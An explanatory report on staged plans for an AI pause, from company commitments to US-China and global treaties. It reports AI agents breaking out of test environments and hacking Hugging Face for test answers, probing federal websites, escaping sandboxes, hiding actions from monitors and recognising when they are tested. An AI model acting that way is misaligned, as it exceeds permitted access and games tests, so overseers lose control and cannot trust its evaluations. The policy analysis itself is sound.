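# Staged strategies for an international AI pause: from company commitments to bilateral and global agreements

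## What is an AI pause, and why would anyone build one in stages?

An AI pause is a stop to the training of AI models more capable than those that already exist, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. It concerns the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Existing models stay in use, so people would still have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, as Rodriguez (2026) explains on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

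Many people who want an AI pause doubt that the world's governments will agree to one without earlier steps. They propose building up to it in stages: one company commits to restraint, its rivals join, a government turns the restraint into law, the United States and China reach an agreement, and other states follow. To explain this gradual approach, this section describes what a pause would stop and why companies find it so hard to slow down even when their leaders say they favour doing so.

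### Pause, pacing, ban, delay

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, provides a current example of a pause. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if its security work falls short. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. The pause is only partial, since smaller research projects continue at Anthropic and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

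Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. Pacing and pausing can overlap. Rodriguez describes a system of safety checkpoints, under which a company builds as fast as it likes until a model shows a dangerous capability, and then must pause work on making that model more powerful until it can prove that the capability is under control. She contrasts this with a speed limit, such as a slowly rising ceiling on the computing power that may go into a single model.

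A permanent ban would have no exit condition, so nothing a developer could show would allow it to resume. Few proposals go that far. An indefinite ban comes close, but it could still end one day. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, mentioned one in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by AI company employees. He wrote that the world may soon urgently want a negotiated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

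Delaying a model's public release does not slow frontier AI development, because training continues. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, give the example of the US government's 30-day early access programme, which lets defenders use a new model to find and patch software flaws before attackers get the same capabilities. The delay may be a sensible precaution, but the developer can keep using the unreleased model in the meantime, including to build its successor. Fist and Khan worry that faster progress would widen the gap between what companies run internally and what the public can see.

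### Why nobody wants to go first

A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would gain from acting together but each has reason not to act alone. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* describe such a problem in their industry, with each company and country under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Rodriguez points out that if a company holds back for a week, its rivals have that week to win over its customers, investors and best researchers.

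In this table, developers A and B each choose to slow or to race, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and are meant mainly to rank the outcomes.

| A's choice | B's choice | Assurance game: payoff to A, B | Prisoner's dilemma: payoff to A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Slow | Race | 0, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Race | Slow | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Race | Race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

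In the assurance game, both developers find racing so dangerous that they value a solo lead (3) less than a shared slowdown (4). If B slows, A does best to slow too. If B races, A does best to race, because racing gives it 2 and slowing gives it 0. A's choice therefore depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B slowing. A's average payoff is 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing, so slowing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A developer could therefore prefer a joint slowdown and think its rival more likely than not to slow, but still race because it puts that probability below two thirds.

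A conditional commitment, in which one side promises to slow if the other does, solves this version. Once B believes A's promise, B chooses between 4 (both slow) and 2 (both race). Neither side has a reason to cheat later, because cheating yields 3 rather than 4.

The prisoner's dilemma differs only in that a solo lead is worth 5, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the market or gain a military advantage. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, because it yields 5 instead of 4 if the other side slows and 2 instead of 0 if the other side races. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed. Promises alone do not help, because B can promise to slow, wait for A to do so, and secretly keep training. A can foresee this, so A keeps racing too.

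Verification, meaning checks by one party on another, could make the bargain hold. Suppose that A catches a cheating B with probability *q*, early enough to resume racing and hold B to a payoff of 2. B's expected payoff from cheating is then 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 3*q*, which is less than the 4 from honest restraint once *q* exceeds one third. With these numbers, checks can miss just under two thirds of cheating and still deter it. But they must be fast, because the calculation assumes that A finds out before B's lead becomes decisive.

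Which game the companies are in depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argues that nobody "wins" by being first to build a system that nobody can control. Companies that believe this are in the assurance game. AI that does its own research, however, could give each company a stronger incentive to keep going. If OpenAI paused for a month today, Rodriguez reasons, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all of the research itself, the same pause might put OpenAI several months behind. She grants that nobody knows whether progress would go like this. But if it would, the development that makes a slowdown most valuable would also make a company that slowed down alone fall furthest behind.

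In both versions of the game, each developer is better off when the other slows, whatever it does itself. Sincere and insincere developers therefore have the same reason to praise restraint, so their praise is weak evidence of whether they are sincere. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented on the employees' letter that coordination becomes possible once everyone in the laboratories, in China and in the United States sees that the others want to slow down too. That is about right for the assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma everyone could know this and still race.

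### Three public appeals

The first large demand for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published that March. Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable by outsiders and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers were to use the time to write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. When critics complained that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no clear meaning, the institute replied that the amount of computation in a training run would serve as a proxy.

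The institute also believed that the companies would like a pause themselves, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to keep going, as in an assurance game. The companies did not pause, and Amodei thinks they were right not to, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

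In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a shorter and more sweeping appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It concerns artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. The signatories want to prohibit its development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, together with "strong public buy-in". The ban need not be permanent, but the conditions for lifting it are loose, because the statement does not specify who would judge the consensus or how anyone would measure the buy-in. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives the number of signatories as 134,015.

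*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI companies, followed in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described this as a request for the ability to brake, and named two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, that helped organise it.

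A copy of the list saved on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September the total on *Pacing the Frontier* had reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Support looks thinner among ordinary staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), repeats a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

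The signatories also disagree with one another, as their comments in akrolsmir's copy show. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned attempt to a panicked one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, objects that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance.

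Critics who want a full halt found the letter too soft. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it opens with AI's potential to do good when, by his account, experts dispute whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is nearer 2–20% or above 90%. Mowshowitz replied that the letter was deliberately ambiguous so that people could sign it without agreeing on how bad the danger is. That seems correct. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but its ambiguity makes it much weaker evidence of how many would use that option, or when.

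### What moved the companies' leaders

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not responded when CNN published *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). A bigger shift came on 12 September, when the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In his essay, published that day, Amodei names two developments that changed his mind.

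One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then speed up the next round. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, commented on the employees' letter that the models take over more of the job every month, from writing infrastructure to designing experiments. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI estimates its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. It is less certain that this work has made the models themselves improve faster. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's own testing suggests a new and steeper trend, while an independent index by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

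The other is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing unreleased models on a set of hacking tasks, with some of their usual refusals switched off. According to OpenAI's account, relayed by The Decoder, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a piece of network software, gained privileges that let them reach a machine with internet access, inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, and broke in. Investigators later found a swarm of cooperating agents. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

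The AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the incident less alarming. On a podcast with Schneider and the journalist Jasmine Sun, he said he was not surprised that a model told to hack did so, and he thought it a very big jump from there to human extinction. Sun answered that years of warnings about extinction had moved few people in the media, but a real break-in at a company did. They may both be right, since Lambert was talking about the danger and Sun about the politics.

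Opponents of a slowdown also question the leaders' motives. David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established firms want rules that would keep competitors out. This suspicion seems reasonable, since a limit on everyone's progress tends to protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect, but the dangers could be real even if it is correct. Another objection is that a slowdown would delay AI's benefits. Fist and Khan favour preparing for a slowdown but still call it a drastic step, because advances in AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour.

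### The five stages

The 2023 letter asked every important developer to stop at once, with governments as the fallback. The staged approach starts with parties who can move now and tries to make it safer for others to follow. In the table's terms, a company that slows alone accepts a loss to raise its rivals' estimate of *p*. A short delay sacrifices little, so it is not very convincing. A law, by contrast, changes the payoffs. A fine worth 2 on any developer that races would cut the payoff for a solo lead from 5 to 3, below the 4 from joint restraint.

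There is dispute about where to begin. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic writes that nobody can do this unless everyone does. Amodei divides the work into three steps, from his own company to the world, and adds that they need not come strictly in order. With the intermediate steps filled in, the ladder has five rungs:

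1. One company delays a training run or lets outside assessors in, without waiting for anyone else. Its rivals remain free to race past it.
2. Several companies promise to slow if the others do. They share the cost, but antitrust law may stand in their way, and they have little means of punishing a member that cheats.
3. One government writes the restraint into law, which binds the unwilling as well as the willing. Its power to punish ends at the border.
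4. Two governments, the United States and China, limit their developers in parallel. No authority stands above them to enforce the bargain, so each has to be able to check on the other.
5. The rest of the world joins, so that a developer cannot escape the limits by moving to a country that never accepted them.

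## What sequences of steps have been proposed?

Five plans set out a sequence of steps in some detail, but their first steps differ. Amodei's plan starts with a company acting alone. The other four start with governments: one with a single country pausing immediately, one with talks between the United States and China, one with a treaty that halts development if AI becomes too dangerous, and one with a US promise to pause for a month when experts declare that the time has come.

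### Starting with a company

Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to take in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to its staff, systems and training process. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally in September 2026. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with evaluators by the end of November.

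Amodei expects good examples to spread through a "race to the top," in which companies compete on safety. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. This evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and a rival gives up much less by copying a testing practice than by delaying a model. Amodei also calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at the other frontier companies.

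In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. The evaluators from the first step make such a deal more credible, because companies are more likely to be caught cheating when evaluators work inside them.

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust rules might prevent a coordinated pause, even a verified one. Amodei wants the companies to have an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argues that companies should set voluntary standards until legislation arrives, because laws take time and AI moves quickly.

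Legislation has since become more important to Amodei's plan. In September he described the second step as coordination among companies, with government support where the law was an obstacle. In November he described it as democratic governments and industry jointly governing the pace of AI development, and outlined principles for a statute. The government could block models it considers unsafe after independent testing, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

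The third step is an agreement with China, which Amodei divides into increasingly ambitious levels. The New Indian Express lists four, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Between these, according to The Indian Express, the two countries could first require developers to test powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend). Later they could agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a full pause is unlikely because each side would find it extremely hard to check on the other.

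He also wants the United States to be further ahead before it negotiates the harder levels. He would tighten controls on chip exports and on the copying of American models, and he believes a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to agree on limits. That timeline is hard to reconcile with his warning that a swarm of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about both timelines, the first two steps and the narrowest deals with China would have to contain the danger for years before a speed limit took effect.

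*The New Indian Express* sees a different tension in Amodei's asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It draws on a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four inputs: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty over whether there is a prize at all. One possible result is the assurance game. In another, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

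The newspaper thinks that Amodei is planning for Subversion. It says that, in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting off the laggard's chips does not end it. If so, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing would do more than export controls to bring about the third step. Export controls could still gain time, which is much of what Amodei wants from them.

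Amodei says the three steps need not come strictly in order. The United States could discuss biological weapons with China before American companies have agreed on anything, and the White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The measures that would slow development depend more on one another. Companies can hardly trust a shared limit on the pace of development without evaluators or some substitute for them, and they may need the government's help to adopt such a limit.

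### Starting with governments

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants individual countries to pause immediately. It would most like the United States, or just California, to do so, since nearly all the leading AI companies are there. PauseAI concedes that no country will hold back for long while others carry on, so it wants a worldwide pause to follow. World leaders would meet at a summit and negotiate a treaty for every member of the United Nations to sign. The treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval to train large models and to release them.

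PauseAI would let developers train a more powerful system only if they could guarantee its safety. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, the pause would become permanent. PauseAI argues that even a safe superintelligence would need strong democratic control, because it would be too powerful for one company or country to control.

PauseAI's plan is weak on how to get from the national pause to the treaty. It does not say how long the first country should keep its pause without a treaty, or what that country should do if the summit fails. Asking every UN member to sign also lets small countries hold up the deal, although few of them could train a frontier model.

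PauseAI's limits are also out of date. Like the 2023 open letter, PauseAI drew the line at GPT-4. It counted a model as stronger if it had more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Developers passed that line long ago, so a country that adopted it today would stop work on many models far weaker than those already in use.

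Even people who want an international deal have not settled whether one country should act before others. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group says the reverse order may be good, partly because it expects slower progress in the United States to slow China down too.

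The sequence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, starts with both countries at once. MIRI has drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and an appendix sketches six stages that might lead to it. MIRI presents these stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommended plan.

1. **Declarations.** The American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They rule out certain uses, and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Both countries start tracking AI chips and research, and start developing ways to verify a later agreement.
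2. **Disclosure.** Senior officials set up secure channels. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other what their most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware runs them, and where their data centres are. They also give notice of major training runs. Other countries begin to disclose some of this voluntarily.
3. **Negotiation and testing.** The two governments negotiate a ban on the largest training runs, limits on AI research and controls on chips. They test methods of checking how the other side uses its chips.
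4. **The agreement.** These limits take effect, and other countries join.
5. **Research.** The world uses the time to work on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power.
6. **Superintelligence.** Developers build it once these problems have solutions.

Each stage is meant to make the next one easier. The reporting forms that the United States and China use with each other become templates for other countries, and the checks they try out on each other become the basis for a wider system. The two governments advance when they trust each other enough and have methods that work. MIRI sets no dates, and no test result or capability forces them to move on.

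This leaves frontier training largely unrestricted until the fourth stage, which is odd given that MIRI wants to stop so soon. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog and suggests braking now. Yet MIRI's second stage only requires a government to tell the other that it is about to accelerate AI development.

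There is still a case for this order, because a ban that neither side could check might collapse as soon as one suspected the other of cheating. Scher, who works at MIRI, admitted that methods for monitoring chip use were at an early stage and that a ban on AI research looked hard to verify. He also pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union developed nuclear arms control through a series of agreements over many years. But the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons when it signed those agreements. MIRI wants to stop superintelligence before anyone has it, so the first three stages would have to be finished before any company builds it.

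In another appendix, MIRI lists steps that could begin today, most of them for governments. Governments would locate AI chips, map smuggling routes, and fund chips that can report their location and the kind of work they are doing. The United States would form a team from several agencies to assess models, identify milestones in AI development, and prepare a response to each milestone in advance. It would also put a body led by the White House in charge of AI strategy and arrange for companies to tell key officials confidentially about important advances.

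The United States and China would set up hotlines. They would also work on common standards to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, from helping people make biological weapons. Countries with large AI industries would share the locations of their biggest data centres and avoid building secret ones. Developers would tighten their security. Public bodies and nonprofits would train experts and run trial inspections using satellite images.

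Hardly any of these steps slow AI development, so a government that opposes a halt could adopt most of them and would have more options if it changed its mind. MIRI considers the steps necessary for a robust agreement, but a country could take all of them without signing one.

### Agreeing now to pause later

The other two plans separate the agreement from the pause. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which governments would agree in advance that development must stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. The treaty would set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power used in training above which a model needs close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could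 order a pause.

The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, whether governments or companies build them. The Observatory believes the treaty can work only if the United States and China join. The Observatory designed it to address the danger of losing control of AI, and leaves mass unemployment and extreme inequality for possible later work.

A conditional treaty is attractive because governments can sign it while they still disagree about the danger. Suppose a government would lose 10 units from a pause and sees a 10% chance that the institutes will ever order one. Its expected loss from signing is 1. If it gains 2 from having its rivals under the same rules, it should sign, even though it would refuse to pause today. But once the institutes order a pause, the expected loss rises to 10, and the government may look for a way to avoid complying.

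A reader commenting on Forethought's plan, described below, also noted that some countries might promise more because they expect never to have to follow through. The governments that sign most readily could be the first to object when they have to keep their promises. On the other hand, evidence strong enough to persuade the institutes might also persuade a doubtful government, and by then auditors would already be inside the companies.

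The institutes would also have to decide what "unacceptable" means. The Observatory cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which set a goal that the chance of damage to a reactor's core be less than 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance of losing control of an AI system, so the institutes would have to rely on judgement. A government that disliked their verdict could easily dispute it.

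Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a pause at the start of an intelligence explosion, which it defines as AI speeding up technological progress about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. A panel of leading experts, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators, would declare when this had begun. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for one month from that declaration and to host an international convention.

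Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and on many other issues that a burst of new technology could raise, including new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and the survival of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

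Forethought wants the threshold to be early enough that AI cannot yet take over and no country is so far ahead that it can ignore threats from the others. It also wants the threshold to be late enough that politicians can see the intelligence explosion coming and negotiators can use AI to help them think. It argues that a declared starting point would be easier for politicians and campaigners to act on than a gradual acceleration.

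The panel could struggle to agree on that point. In autumn 2026, its members would have had conflicting evidence from Anthropic and Epoch AI on whether progress had sped up at all.

The pause lasts only a month so that the United States can stop and still be ahead, provided it leads by well over a month. The delegates can extend the convention if they need to. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could apply pressure by forming a union and refusing to work past the threshold unless the government kept its promise.

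A one-month lead may not be enough, though. By Rodriguez's reasoning, a one-month pause could set the leader back by far more than a month once AI does the research, which is when Forethought's pause would begin. The plan therefore depends on other countries pausing too. It offers them a seat at a convention where the United States would probably still make the decisions. Forethought compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter it says was almost entirely an American text.

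Forethought published the plan as work in progress and raises several objections to it. One is that the United States might be so powerful after the explosion that it could ignore any treaty it had signed. Forethought answers that the negotiators could include measures to keep the treaties enforceable, such as an agreement to continue AI development as an international project. The alternative it takes most seriously is regulating all these matters now. It prefers to wait for better information and better AI assistance, and expects that scheduling a convention would prompt governments to do much of the drafting beforehand.

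| Plan | First mover | Trigger | What is restricted | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic, then other companies | None for the first step | The speed at which AI improves, above all through recursive self-improvement | Continued progress at a slower pace, with whatever limits China will accept |
| MIRI | The United States and China | None; the two governments advance as trust and verification improve | Little at first; from stage four, large training runs and AI research | Superintelligence, once the world knows how to build it safely |
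| PauseAI | One country, preferably the United States | None; the pause starts at once | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | A UN treaty and an agency that approves training, or a permanent halt |
| Existential Risk Observatory | A group of states including the United States and China | AI safety institutes find the risk unacceptable | Models above a compute threshold need audits; development stops if the institutes order it | Permanent oversight with the power to pause |
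| Forethought | The United States | An expert panel declares that an intelligence explosion has begun | All frontier development, for one month | Treaties on AI and the other upheavals it causes |

### Slow or stop?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent that time on alignment.

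Critics who want a full stop see little benefit in slowing down if AI development continues in the wrong direction. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei as proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50. He changed the 50 to 85 after Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving future models.

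Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, though Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. The 60 to 90 days that he suggests for legislation would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is much closer. Even this probably overstates the delay, since researchers could keep making progress with the previous model while they waited.

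The fog comparison does not quite settle the argument for stopping, because slowing down is sensible if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. The disagreement is largely about how well tests can reveal danger before it arrives. Amodei is hopeful because he thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. Scher thinks nobody knows where the danger begins, so the only safe choice is to stop well before it.

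A bill from US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. This goes further than PauseAI's proposal, which would allow superintelligence if developers could make it safe and keep it under democratic control.

### Who acts first, and when?

A company can act as soon as its leaders decide to, as Anthropic did. A government first needs the support of legislators or a president, which is hard to get in the United States. The New Indian Express reported that the US president called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay. The four plans that begin with governments all need American cooperation at or near the start. Amodei's plan can begin without it, but its second step requires the US government to grant a waiver or pass a law. Starting with a company postpones the political problem and might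 give politicians a working example to copy.

Amodei and PauseAI both want some immediate action, though in very different amounts. The Observatory and Forethought would pause only after a trigger, which requires less of governments now and spares them an unnecessary pause if the danger never comes. But a trigger can also become an excuse for inaction, and one reader objected that under Forethought's plan everyone might wait for an explosion that never happens and neglect dangers that build up gradually. This is less of a risk with the Observatory's treaty, because its audits would start before any pause.

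Waiting for a trigger also works only if testers notice the danger, officials accept the finding, and developers stop before the danger becomes unmanageable. Forethought expects the explosion to build over months or a few years, which might be long enough. It admits that its plan would not help if the explosion took only days or weeks, and suggests that governments could agree beforehand on a pause that starts as soon as the experts declare the threshold crossed.

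## What can one company do on its own?

A company can slow down or speed up again without anyone's permission, so a rival deciding whether to follow needs a reason to believe its pledge. A credible pledge has a clear trigger, a defined scope, outside verification, an exit condition and a penalty for breaking it.

The trigger is the observable event or test result that brings the commitment into force. "We will pause if our models become dangerous" is a weak trigger, because the company judges what counts as dangerous and must do so when it has the most to lose by pausing. "We will pause if a model breaks out of its test environment" is better, because people can usually agree on whether that has happened.

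The scope of a pause is what the company agrees to stop. Stopping training prevents the company from creating a stronger model. Stopping internal use prevents its newest model from helping to build a successor, or from doing damage before anyone outside the company has heard of it. A company that only holds back a release can still train stronger models and use them internally. Internal use can be risky. OpenAI describes a new model that kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in situations where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

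An outside check lets someone who does not work for the company see whether it is keeping its word. The exit condition is what must happen before the company resumes. A fixed date is easy to check but may arrive before anyone has solved the problem. A safety standard avoids this, but someone has to judge whether the company has met it.

A penalty for breaking the pledge is the hardest part for a company to supply alone. It could deposit money with a third party, who would give it away if evaluators reported a breach, but none of the pledges below includes anything like that. A company that broke one would face embarrassment and whatever response its staff, customers and investors chose.

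### OpenAI stops and restarts

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

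OpenAI was also cautious because early evidence suggested that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

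The Critical level is a fairly good trigger because it describes things a model can or cannot do. The exit condition was looser. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before it restarted the largest run but did not specify how much. It wrote the new safety requirements itself and decided when it had met them.

Some of those requirements are demanding. If OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

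OpenAI also had encouraging test results. It built traps that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests with its usual safeguards off, and that Astra never did. But Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez's account of work by the researchers who ran its safety tests. She adds that the researchers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Any exit condition based on how a model behaves in tests has this weakness, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

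The next pause came in September, after an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again as AI developed.

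ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after 11 days by the company's own count. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before it resumed training.

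OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on its announcements, would have stayed paused three weeks longer than OpenAI. Outsiders had also confirmed little about OpenAI's security. Two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

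Anthropic's own summer pause was even harder to follow from outside. On 14 August the company said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the two companies as publicly diverging. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that about two weeks later Anthropic revealed it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, after its own incidents, which it had reported in late July. The two statements may be compatible, since the pause was partial. But an undisclosed pause cannot encourage other companies to slow down, even if it makes the company safer.

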